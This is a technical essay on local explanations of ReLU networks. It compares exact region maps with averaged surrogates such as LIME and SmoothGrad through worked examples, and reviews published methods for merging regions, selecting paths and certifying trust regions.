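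The less stable of two explanations can be the more accurate one. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough that the correct feature weights can be taken directly from them. LIME's explanations were the least stable of the three but the closest to the correct weights.

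## Is averaging over regions a defect or a feature

At x = 0.9, the region map of f has slope +1, while the Gaussian surrogate of width 0.5 has slope +0.12, because it averages the slopes of all the regions its samples reach. The arguments for and against this averaging vary in strength.

### A slope the network never applies

The slopes of f are 0, +1 and −1, so no region has slope 0.12. If x rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the output rises by 0.05, but a slope of 0.12 would give a rise of only about 0.006. Anyone who wants an explanation to describe what the model computes will count this as an error.

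However, 0.12 is the exact slope of a related function. Let F(x) be the average output of f after we add Gaussian noise of width 0.5 to x. Moving x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of F is the average slope of f over the copies, which is the surrogate's weight. Some systems predict this way because averaging the outputs for noisy copies makes predictions more robust. For such a system, the point-faithful slope is 0.12 rather than +1. Yeh and colleagues point out that the gradient of such a system is the SmoothGrad explanation of the original network.

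The average also makes sense if x is an imprecise measurement. If a sensor reads 0.9 with a typical error of 0.5, the true value may well be above 1, where f is falling. But if x is known exactly and the question is about a small change, the objection still applies.

### Opposite slopes cancel

Averaging can also hide an important feature. Take the network

h(x₁, x₂) = |x₁| + 0.1·x₂

which four hidden neurons can compute, since |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) and x₂ = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). At the input (0.1, 1), the region map gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0.1.

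With a Gaussian surrogate of width 1, about 54% of the samples have a positive x₁ and a slope of +1, and 46% have a negative x₁ and a slope of −1. The average slope is 0.08, so the surrogate ranks x₁ below x₂, although x₁ causes 97% of the output variance over the same samples.

A weight near 0 is correct if the question is whether raising x₁ tends to raise the output. Suppose x₁ is a patient's deviation from normal body temperature and h is a risk score. Both fever and hypothermia raise the risk, so for a patient near normal temperature, a rise in temperature is about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But most people who see a weight of 0.08 will conclude that the model ignores temperature.

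The surrogate's R² is only about 0.04 here, which is some warning. Another remedy is to square the slopes before averaging them, so opposite signs cannot cancel.

| Score at (0.1, 1), width 1 | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Region map's weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average slope | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Average squared slope | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the slope | 0.99 | 0 |

Squaring the slopes ranks x₁ first again but loses the direction of its effect. The variance of the slope also ranks x₁ first, but it gives x₂ a score of 0 because the slope in x₂ never changes. Neither score predicts the output, so neither is a linear explanation.

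### Someone has to choose the width

The surrogate's slope at x = 0.9 is +0.95 with a width of 0.05, +0.12 with a width of 0.5, and −0.29 with a width of 2. A developer who wants a particular sign can therefore choose a width that gives it.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), who introduced the method in *SmoothGrad*, chose the width of the noise by eye. They compared saliency maps of photographs at several noise levels and preferred a width of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They found that the best level depended on the image, and they had no quantitative test for choosing it.

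Sometimes there is a good reason to choose a particular width, such as matching the error of a measuring instrument or the size of the changes a loan applicant could realistically make. Otherwise, it is better to report the slope at several widths. For f, the three slopes together show that the output is rising at 0.9 but soon falls, which no single slope shows.

The region map avoids this choice, but its range of validity varies by input. Training determines the size of each region, so one applicant's slope may hold for large changes and another's only for tiny ones. This difference would be visible in the conditions that OpenBox reports, but not in the weights alone.

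### Samples unlike any real input

If x is a proportion, it must lie between 0 and 1, so about 46% of the samples at x = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 are impossible inputs. The slope of f is +1 at every possible input, and the surrogate's slope is 0.12 only because the samples include impossible ones.

This happens with images too, where noise pushes about half the samples of a pure white pixel beyond the maximum brightness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to such samples, and puts the proportion out of bounds at up to 12.6%. That figure is plausible, because if pixel values were spread evenly over their range, noise with a width of 15% of that range would push about 12% of them out of bounds.

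Drawing only valid samples fixes the example, since every one of them gives a slope of +1. It only partly fixes the problem for photographs, because a picture with independent noise in every pixel doesn't look like a real photograph even if all its values are valid. For tabular data, we can at least give the noise the same correlations as the data, because the averaging result holds for any invertible covariance matrix. Smilkov and colleagues also tried adding noise during training, so that the network had already been trained on noisy inputs. They got their clearest maps by adding noise both in training and in the explanation.

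The region map also has this problem. A pixel's weight describes the effect of changing that pixel alone, but two real photographs hardly ever differ in only one pixel. Still, a small change to one pixel leaves the image almost the same, while a perturbation drawn from a wide Gaussian can move it into regions that no real image reaches.

### The slope at one point can be an accident

One argument for averaging is that the slope at the input may be unrepresentative. Smilkov and colleagues moved along a straight line from a photograph to a slightly noisier copy that a person could not tell apart from the original. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but its partial derivatives with respect to one pixel changed a lot. They concluded that such changes may be "essentially meaningless local variations".

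Yeh and colleagues give an example with two features, a and b, in which the single gradient misleads. When a is larger than b, the function is

- a − n/2 if n is even
- b + (n + 1)/2 if n is odd

where n is a − b rounded down. The function is continuous, and as b rises it looks like a staircase with sloping risers. Its slope in b alternates between 0 and 1, changing each time b rises by one.

At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears not to matter. But if b rises by 4, to 15.9, the output rises to 18. Averaging over a wide neighbourhood gives b a weight of about 0.5, which predicts a rise of about 2. The average is therefore more accurate than the local gradient for a change of this size, even though no region has a weight of 0.5 for b.

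It is harder to say how common such accidents are in real networks. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied how the gradients of ReLU networks vary between inputs. It began with randomly initialised networks that had one input and 200 neurons per layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually with the input, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost no help in predicting the gradient at the next.

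They explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output whose neurons are all on. In a randomly initialised network, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. A neuron that is on for one input then has a one-in-two chance of being on for the other, and a path through L layers is shared with probability

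1/2^L

This is also the correlation between the two gradients. With ten layers it is about 0.001.

Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. These make the correlation fall more slowly, as (3/4)^L, which is about 0.06 for ten layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training, slows the fall further, making the correlation proportional to 1/√L.

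This result supports averaging less than it first appears to. It describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to shrink as a network learns. Their assumption about shared neurons also fits two unrelated inputs better than two nearly identical ones. The evidence from trained networks is mixed. In the pixel tests described earlier, the weights that OpenAPI recovered from one tiny region still identified pixels that influenced the output far outside that region, which would be unlikely if the gradients were pure noise.

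If the gradients were pure noise with a mean of 0, averaging would not help, because the average would approach 0. Averaging helps when each slope combines a stable trend with local fluctuations, as in the staircase. Smilkov and colleagues concede that a noisy map may describe the network faithfully, because the network may rely on pixels scattered across the image.

### When smoothing makes an explanation more faithful

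Yeh and colleagues proved two theorems about averaging an explanation over a neighbourhood. The first bounds the averaged explanation's max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by at most a distance r. This is never more than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over the neighbourhood.

Smoothing can still raise sensitivity at some inputs. At x = 0.7 with r = 0.2, the region map of f has a max-sensitivity of 0, because f has the same slope from 0.5 to 0.9, while the Gaussian surrogate of width 0.5 has a max-sensitivity of 0.25. The theorem still holds because the region map's max-sensitivity averages about 0.65 over the neighbourhood, which includes inputs near the boundaries, where the map is very sensitive.

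The second theorem concerns infidelity, the average squared error in predicting how the output changes under a perturbation I. Write Δ(x) for the actual change, f(x) − f(x − I), and w(z) for the original explanation at a nearby point z. The theorem uses two ratios:

C₁ = E[(Δ(z) − Δ(x))²] / E[(I·w(z) − Δ(x))²]

C₂ = E[(average over z of I·w(z) − Δ(x))²] / E[(I·w(z) − Δ(x))²]

Each is the largest value over all inputs x. C₁ is small if the network responds to the perturbation in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, even though the explanations there predict that response badly. C₂ is small if the errors of those explanations tend to cancel. It is never above 1. The theorem then states that

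infidelity of the average ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original

Yeh and colleagues give the condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71, but that is too loose. Their bound has the factor C₂/(1 − 2√C₁), whose denominator is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. At C₁ = 0.5 the bound would be negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Their proof works if C₁ is below 1/4. Using the triangle inequality for root-mean-square errors in the last step gives the factor C₂/(1 − √C₁)² instead, which is smaller and valid for any C₁ below 1. With either factor, smoothing is guaranteed to reduce infidelity only if the factor is below 1, and only relative to the average infidelity over the neighbourhood.

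The staircase is a best case for the theorem. Suppose the perturbation raises or lowers b by 4, and we average the gradients over an interval of length 2 in b. As long as b stays below a, the output changes by exactly 2 at every point, so C₁ is 0. The slope in b is 0 on half the interval and 1 on the other half, so the errors cancel and C₂ is also 0. At (20, 11.9), the gradient has an infidelity of 4 and the averaged gradient has an infidelity of 0.

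For f at x = 0.5, with perturbations of ±0.1, the region map has zero infidelity. Averaging over a width of 0.5 lowers the slope to 0.52 and raises the infidelity to about 0.002. C₁ is about 0.95 at this input, so the original theorem does not apply, and the revised factor is far too large to be useful. Smoothing should therefore help when users ask about changes larger than the fluctuations in slope and the network responds to those changes similarly across the neighbourhood.

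Yeh and colleagues also measured the effect of smoothing on real classifiers, averaging the results over 50 images per data set. On handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient lowered its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. As they widened the smoothing from 0.1 to 2, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose. In separate tests that multiplied the gradients by the input, smoothing small colour photographs' gradients lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 but did not lower sensitivity. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it lowered infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24.

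The lower infidelity that came with smoothing did not visibly help people. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to tell from the explanations which one each model used. People were right 47% of the time with gradients and 50% with smoothed gradients, which is no better than guessing and a difference of one answer out of 32. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity for this task, using perturbations that removed either the half with the picture or the half with the caption. Matching the perturbations to the question seems to have mattered far more than smoothing.

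### Tests that retrain the network

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by looking at its maps, which they found consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients in a random sample of 200 images. But people expect to see a clear picture of the object, so the maps' coherence is weak evidence about what the network uses.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used a stricter test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They ranked the pixels of every image with an explanation method, replaced the top-ranked ones with an average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. If the removed pixels were informative, the new network should do badly. Retraining prevents the network from failing merely because the altered images differ from those it was trained on. They repeated this on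 three photograph datasets, training five new networks for each method and each fraction of pixels removed.

Plain gradients did worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, did even worse. The variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

Cancellation could explain this pattern, since

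average squared slope = (average slope)² + variance of the slope

SmoothGrad reports only the average slope. Hooker and colleagues found that in many images this average was much smaller than you would expect from the average squared slope, so most of the information was in the variance. The pixels resembled x₁ in the network h, where the slope along x₁ is large but changes sign.

SmoothGrad's poor result may have other explanations. Ranking pixels by signed slope puts strongly negative ones last, even if the network depends on them. Squaring single gradients, without averaging, raised their performance from below random to slightly above it, so ranking by sign accounts for part of the poor result. However, squaring alone gave far smaller gains than squaring and averaging. Hooker and colleagues also averaged only 15 noisy copies per image, whereas Smilkov and colleagues saw improvements up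 to about 50 copies.

The test is also biased. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each picture in a data set of birds. A network retrained on pictures missing scattered random pixels was still 71% accurate, but one retrained on pictures missing a single random rectangle was only 28% accurate, because neighbouring pixels could no longer fill in what was missing. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a much better explanation, even though neither way of removing pixels used the network.

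Song and colleagues then blurred the saliency maps from several methods. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network. Blurring did about as well on a revised version of the test designed to remove other biases. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. A method that highlights scattered pixels can score badly even if the network uses those pixels.

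ROAR also scores a newly trained network, so it measures which pixels are useful for the task more directly than it measures which pixels the original network used. The negative results are a good reason not to assume that averaging signed slopes improves an explanation, but they are not strong evidence that averaging makes it worse.

### Two networks that are almost the same

A more mathematical argument for averaging starts from two networks whose outputs are nearly equal everywhere. Add a small bump to f:

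b(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.885) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.895) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.905)

The bump rises from 0 at x = 0.885 to 0.02 at x = 0.895 and returns to 0 at x = 0.905, so the outputs of f and f + b never differ by more than 0.02. But at x = 0.9 the bump has slope −2, which changes the region map's slope from +1 to −1. A narrower bump of the same height could make this change as large as we like.

The Gaussian surrogate cannot change so much. By the covariance formula that Agarwal and colleagues derived, its weight on feature i is the covariance of that feature with the output, divided by σ². Covariance is linear in the output, so if D is the difference between two networks' outputs, their weights differ by

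E[(aᵢ − xᵢ)·D(a)] / σ²

If D is never larger than ε in absolute value, this difference is at most ε·E|aᵢ − xᵢ| / σ². The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ·√(2/π), so

difference in weight ≤ √(2/π)·ε/σ ≈ 0.8·ε/σ

No smaller constant works, because D could jump from −ε to +ε at the input, and a ReLU network can approximate such a jump as closely as we like. The same argument works in any direction, including the direction in which the two weight vectors differ, so the bound also limits the length of their difference, however many features there are.

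| Explanation at x = 0.9 | Slope for f | Slope with the bump | Change | Largest change for ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region map | +1 | −1 | 2 | no limit |
| Surrogate, σ = 0.05 | +0.954 | +0.951 | 0.003 | 0.32 |
| Surrogate, σ = 0.5 | +0.123 | +0.123 | 0.000003 | 0.032 |

This bound limits how much a surrogate changes when the model changes, whereas the Lipschitz bound in the previous section covers changes to the input. This matters to a bank that retrains its network every month, because customers can reasonably expect nearly the same explanations if the new network makes nearly the same predictions.

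Even if retrained networks differ by more than ε at a few inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that their surrogates' weights differ by at most the root-mean-square difference between the networks' outputs over the neighbourhood, divided by σ. These bounds assume unlimited samples, so two fits with separate samples will also differ by seed noise. The bump shows only what can happen, not how much region maps change in practice when someone retrains a network.

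### Continuity in the model

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) makes a version of this idea a requirement. If the largest difference in output between a model f and each successive model in a sequence goes to 0, then the explanations of those models at each input must approach the explanation of f at that input.

The region map fails this requirement. If the bump's height and width shrink in the same proportion, with x = 0.9 kept on its falling side, the networks approach f, but their slope at 0.9 stays at −1 instead of approaching +1. The Gaussian surrogate satisfies the requirement because its weights can differ by at most 0.8·ε/σ, which goes to 0 with ε.

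Taimeskhanov and Garreau also require linearity, which means that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. For continuous models with all features between 0 and 1, any method that meets both requirements has the form

score of feature i = ∫ f(y) dμᵢ(y)

Here μᵢ assigns a positive or negative weight to each part of the input space. It depends on the input being explained but not on the model. In their words, "doing feature attribution is equivalent to choosing a family of measures".

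The theorem does not strictly cover Gaussian samples, because they can fall outside that range, but the covariance formula already has this form. The surrogate multiplies the output at each sample y by (yᵢ − xᵢ)/σ² and by the Gaussian density, so the weight is positive where yᵢ is above xᵢ and negative where it is below. If the model's output changes by at most ε, any score of this form changes by at most ε times the total absolute weight. For the surrogate, that total is 0.8/σ, which gives the bound.

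We can estimate the slope of f at x from two outputs, as (f(x + t) − f(x − t))/(2t). The absolute weights on these outputs sum to 1/t, which grows without limit as t shrinks to 0, so an exact gradient has no finite set of weights.

For ReLU networks, Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive a formula that uses the region maps. If all the weights are positive, we can compute the integral by evaluating each region map at its region's centre of mass, multiplying by the region's total weight, and summing over regions. We can check this on the Gaussian surrogate's value at x = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. The samples between 0 and 1 average 0.613, where the map y = x gives 0.613. The samples above 1 average 1.365, where the map y = 2 − x gives 0.635. Weighting these two values by their regions' shares of the samples gives 0.543 × 0.613 + 0.421 × 0.635, or about 0.60, as in the earlier table.

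Continuity in the model is an argument against infinitely small steps, but it doesn't require averaging over a neighbourhood. Occlusion compares only two outputs, so if each changes by at most ε, its score changes by at most 2ε. A slope estimated with a fixed step is also continuous in the model.

### An auditor may want the accident

An auditor of one particular network may not care what a nearly identical network would do. Suppose a bank uses f + b as a credit score and approves applicants who score at least 0.908. An applicant with x = 0.9 scores 0.910 and is approved. An applicant with x = 0.904 scores 0.906 and is rejected, even though a higher x is supposed to help. The region map at 0.9 shows that the score falls there as x increases. The surrogate of width 0.5 gives almost the same slope as it would without the bump, so it does not reveal the anomaly the auditor needs to find.

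The region map's sensitivity to small differences between models is an advantage for this purpose. The unfair refusal is a fact about the network in use, and it would be just as unfair if training had produced it by accident. Someone who controls the model or the input can make either kind of explanation misleading, so an auditor should not rely on a single explanation.

The region map reveals the anomaly only if the auditor checks an applicant who falls on the falling side of the bump. That side is 0.01 wide, so an applicant chosen uniformly at random from the range 0 to 2 has a one in 200 chance of landing on it. To find such anomalies reliably, an auditor has to work through the neighbouring regions as well, keeping each region's map and conditions separate.

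## Methods between one region and a fixed neighbourhood

An auditor can explore f around x = 0.9 one region at a time. For example, switching on the second neuron leads to the region above 1. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use such steps to explain networks that control autonomous systems. To show why a network did not choose some other action, they start in the input's region and flip one neuron at a time until they reach a region where the network chooses that action.

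This approach does no averaging and keeps every map exact, but the search may pass through very many regions. Other methods give up some exactness to get fewer maps, or maps that hold for more inputs.

### Merging regions with similar maps

In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) start from the maps of the regions that contain training data. They measure the difference between two maps by the Euclidean distance between their weights and intercepts, and repeatedly merge the most similar ones, but only when the regions' data lie close together. They then merge groups with few training inputs into a larger group nearby and fit a new linear model to each final group.

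For f, the distance between the maps y = 0 and y = x is 1, and the distance between y = x and y = 2 − x is about 2.8. Reducing three maps to two therefore merges the region below 0 with the region between 0 and 1. If the data are spread evenly between −1 and 2, the merged map for inputs up to 1 is y = 0.25 + 0.5x. At x = 0.9 it gives 0.70 instead of 0.90, and its slope is midway between the two original slopes. The map above 1 stays exact. Merging thus averages over whole regions and gives every input in a group the same explanation.

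Sudjianto and colleagues compared the merged models with the original networks on test data, repeating the experiment 100 times. The AUC in the table is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Data | Measure | Network | Merged models | Average number of merged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | squared error (lower is better) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |
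| Two noisy circles | AUC (higher is better) | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices | squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| Home credit lines | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

The loss is large for the two simulated data sets, where the true relationship curves strongly. For the credit data, one or two linear models did as well as a network whose training data occupied 7,423 regions in one run. The number of regions is therefore a poor measure of how nonlinear a network is in practice.

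In a case study of mortgage defaults, Sudjianto and colleagues reduced 62 regions to three, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest group held about 85% of the loans, and the most important variables there were the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house price. In a group where 90% of borrowers defaulted, the most important variable was whether the borrower was already behind on payments.

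However, they fit the three new models to the true outcomes, not to the network's outputs. A higher AUC shows that these models predict defaults better than the network, so they must sometimes disagree with it. The models could replace the network well, but they do not explain it faithfully. Refitting them to the network's logits would fix this, though the result would still be approximate wherever regions with different maps had been merged.

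Cheng and colleagues also group regions and fit a simple model to each group. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that simplifies the network itself. It shifts the biases of neurons that rarely switch so that they stop switching, and merges neurons whose boundaries nearly coincide. For one small, randomly initialised network, the simplified version's outputs matched the original's with an R² of 0.998. An exact region map of the simplified network is only an approximate map of the original.

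### Following only some of the neurons

A region map depends on the state of every hidden neuron. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) instead select a connected set of neurons, which they call a path. In the simplest case, a path has one neuron per layer, and multiplying the weights along it gives its linear model. When every neuron on the path is on, this model is an exact part of the network's calculation, whatever the other neurons do. It therefore applies to more inputs than a region map but leaves out the contributions of the other paths.

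In f, the path through the first neuron contributes x at every input above 0, and the path through the second contributes −2(x − 1) at every input above 1. At x = 1.1 both neurons are active, and the two contributions add up to the region map, 2 − x. But Lim and colleagues keep only neurons that favour the predicted class. If f is the logit for "yes" and the logit for "no" is 0, their rule keeps the first neuron and drops the second. The explanation is then stable, with slope +1 at both 0.9 and 1.1, but the network's output has slope −1 at 1.1.

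Lim and colleagues regard leaving out the opposing paths as an advantage, because a full region map can convey "mixed messages". But the omission can also mislead, as their own example shows. A small network has two active paths at the input (1, 4), and the path they keep has weights of −1 on x₁ and +1 on x₂, which suggests that raising x₂ slightly would raise the output. It would actually change nothing, because the two paths' weights on x₂ cancel, leaving the region map with weights of −2 and 0.

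They also compared the two approaches on a ten-class image classifier. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, as in the earlier pixel tests. The insertion test adds them instead, and a good explanation should make the class probability rise quickly.

| Explanation | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Region map's weights | 0.822 | 0.255 |
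| Region map's weights times the input | 0.883 | 0.215 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Selected paths | 0.936 | 0.179 |

The selected paths did clearly better than the full activation pattern. But the method picks neurons because they support a class, and the tests measure the probability of that class, so the method has an advantage. Integrated gradients, which average over many regions, did about as well without selecting any neurons.

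Separating paths can still help with debugging. The classifier misclassified a photograph of a mantis as a prison, and the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars. A single list of weights would have mixed the evidence for "prison" with the evidence for "mantis".

In deep networks, paths often cover only the upper layers. In that case, Lim and colleagues linearise the lower layers in the usual way. This again fixes every neuron in those layers, so the explanation still changes whenever one of them switches on or off.

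### A few local models for a whole data set

One could also keep a few of the existing local models and discard the rest, instead of merging them into new ones. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) start with several hundred local models, which can be gradients, LIME explanations or other surrogates. They test every model on every input and count an input as covered by a model if the model's error there is within a chosen tolerance. A greedy algorithm then selects one model at a time, always taking the one that helps most.

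For a given number of models, this method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The recommended version also takes average error into account.

If the inputs to f are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the tolerance is 0.1, the map y = x covers 52.5% of them. Adding y = 2 − x covers the rest, and both maps stay exact in their own regions. The selection step does no averaging, so any averaging comes from the method that produced the local models.

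Coverage depends only on the output, though, not the slope. The Gaussian surrogate fitted at 0.9 with σ = 0.5 has a slope of 0.12, and its line crosses f twice. It covers about 20% of the inputs, but its slope is wrong at all of them.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on twelve data sets, using neural networks for four of them and other kinds of model for the rest. About five local models were usually enough to match or nearly match the test error of the full set, and sometimes their error was lower. A smaller set can do better because a new input has no local model of its own, so the method uses the one assigned to the nearest training input. A local model chosen because it works for many inputs will probably work better on a new one.

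On census data used to predict income, even a single linear model had a lower test error than the full set of local models. But it covered only about 60% of the training inputs, so many of its explanations were poor despite its low average error.

The selection takes seconds, but someone first has to compute the local models. Starting with 500 was generally enough. A more serious problem is that the inputs assigned to one model need not form a connected region, so users get a short list of models without a simple rule for when each applies.

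### Surrogates that bend

The methods so far use several linear models. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* instead proposes HF-LIME, which uses a single surrogate that can change slope. It builds this surrogate from hinge functions such as max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), where t is the position of the bend. ReLU neurons compute these functions, so a sum of hinges is a small ReLU network.

Between 0 and 2, one bend is enough to reproduce f exactly:

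f(x) = 1 − max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose the samples around 0.9 are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. The best straight line has a slope of 0.30 and a root-mean-square error of 0.14. The surrogate with a bend at 1 has no error and recovers both slopes, +1 below 1 and −1 above it. HF-LIME takes its possible bend positions from the samples, so in practice it would place the bend close to 1 rather than exactly there.

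HF-LIME loses this advantage if it reports one weight per feature. It uses the hinge coefficients as contributions and combines those that belong to the same feature. Here both coefficients are −1, so their sum is −2, which is not the slope of f anywhere. Reporting the bend and the slope on each side would be better.

The running example also suits hinges unusually well. But in the network g, the slopes change along the diagonal line x₂ = x₁, which no hinge in a single feature can follow. In large networks, if a neighbourhood covers hundreds of regions, a surrogate with a few bends still averages over most of them.

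The experiments used five data sets, three kinds of model and six neighbourhood widths. HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. Much of that gain came from better sampling, because LEMON, which has a linear surrogate and the same sampling as HF-LIME, cut LIME's error by 47%. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's. For the neural networks alone, the average reduction in the published figures was about 23%, and LEMON did better in two of 30 cases.

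The benefit varied with width. On the diabetes data, the surrogate's error on the neural network fell from 0.015 with LEMON to 0.001 with HF-LIME at a width of 0.1, but only from 0.192 to 0.185 at a width of 4. All these surrogates were fitted to probabilities, so some of their bends may come from the curve of softmax rather than the network's region boundaries.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use a different flexible surrogate in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. They fit a decision tree to the samples, convert it into a small neural network with gradual splits instead of abrupt ones, and train the network further. The table compares this surrogate with a linear one as explanations of a neural network with four hidden layers. The stability columns give the average cosine similarity between explanations of the same input from different random samples, and between explanations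 of neighbouring inputs.

| Data | R², linear | R², neural tree | Seed stability, linear | Seed stability, neural tree | Input stability, linear | Input stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.994 | 0.943 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.980 | 0.816 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
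| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.984 | 0.931 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The neural tree had higher R² on seven of the eight data sets, but lower seed stability on all eight. Its input stability was higher on four and lower on four. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that more variation between runs can increase the chance of finding a better explanation. This is little help to a user who runs the method once and can't tell whether the result is one of the better ones.

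They also prove that the slope of a fixed neural tree changes continuously with the input. But the method fits a new tree for each input, so this result does not guarantee that nearby inputs get similar explanations.

### Measuring how far an explanation holds

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, keep an explanation fixed and look for the largest cube around an input in which the explanation's error never exceeds a chosen tolerance. Their method, Ecertify, queries the model at random points in a cube. It tries a larger cube if the error is within the tolerance at every sampled point, and a smaller one otherwise.

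For f at x = 0.9, we can work out the answers exactly. The table shows how far from 0.9, in both directions, each explanation stays within the tolerance.

| Explanation at 0.9 | No error allowed | Error up to 0.1 | Error up to 0.25 | Error up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region map, y = x | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Gaussian surrogate, σ = 0.5 | none | none | none | 0.89 |
| Surrogate with a bend at 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.4 |

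The region map remains usable for some distance beyond the region's boundary if small errors are acceptable. The Gaussian surrogate has no trust region at the smaller tolerances because its error at the input is 0.30. At a tolerance of 0.5, however, it stays within the tolerance over a much wider interval than the region map does.

Dhurandhar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared LIME with SHAP. LIME's trust regions were typically much larger. But for one credit applicant, LIME's error at the input itself exceeded the tolerance of 0.25, so LIME had no trust region, while SHAP had one.

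Ecertify only queries the model, so its guarantee is probabilistic. If the error exceeds the tolerance at a fraction q of a cube's points, n uniform queries miss all of those points with probability about e^(−nq). When that fraction is one in a thousand, 1,000 queries miss them all 37% of the time, and 10,000 queries almost never do. For a ReLU network with known weights, no sampling is necessary. The error is linear within each region, so linear programming can find its largest value there, but this has to be repeated for every region that the cube touches.

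A cube also lets all features change at once, which makes the test strict for inputs with many features. In one of Dhurandhar and colleagues' tests, each weight was wrong by 0.25 and the tolerance was 0.25. The correct half-width was 1 with one feature and 0.001 with 1,000, because the errors add up in the cube's corners. Few realistic changes to an image would resemble those corners.

Certified explanations can be reused for other inputs inside the cube. On the credit data, reusing them cut the number of queries by about 80% compared with running LIME for every applicant.

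### What someone still has to choose

Each of these methods has settings that affect the explanation.

| Method | Choices | Values in the published work |
|---|---|---|
| Merging regions | number of groups, smallest group | up to 20 groups, about 30 inputs |
| Selected paths | number of layers, neurons per layer, importance threshold | threshold of 1 divided by the number of classes |
| ExplainReduce | number of models, error tolerance | about 5 models, tolerance at the 30th percentile of the original model's training errors |
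| Bending surrogates | neighbourhood width, number of bends | widths from 0.1 to 4 |
| Trust regions | error tolerance, number of queries | tolerance of 0.25, 10 to 10,000 queries |

Seppäläinen and colleagues found that ExplainReduce's test error hardly changed when they moved the tolerance between the 10th and 50th percentiles. But for f, raising the tolerance from 0.25 to 0.5 changes whether the region map or the Gaussian surrogate has the larger trust region.

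The acceptable error depends on the decision being made, so it cannot be determined from training data. An error of 0.1 in a credit score may not matter to an applicant far above the cut-off, but it could reverse the decision for one just above it. Requiring an exact fit removes the need to choose a tolerance, but it usually restricts the explanation to a single region. OpenAPI, for example, can shrink its cube without a preset final width only because it rejects every inexact fit.
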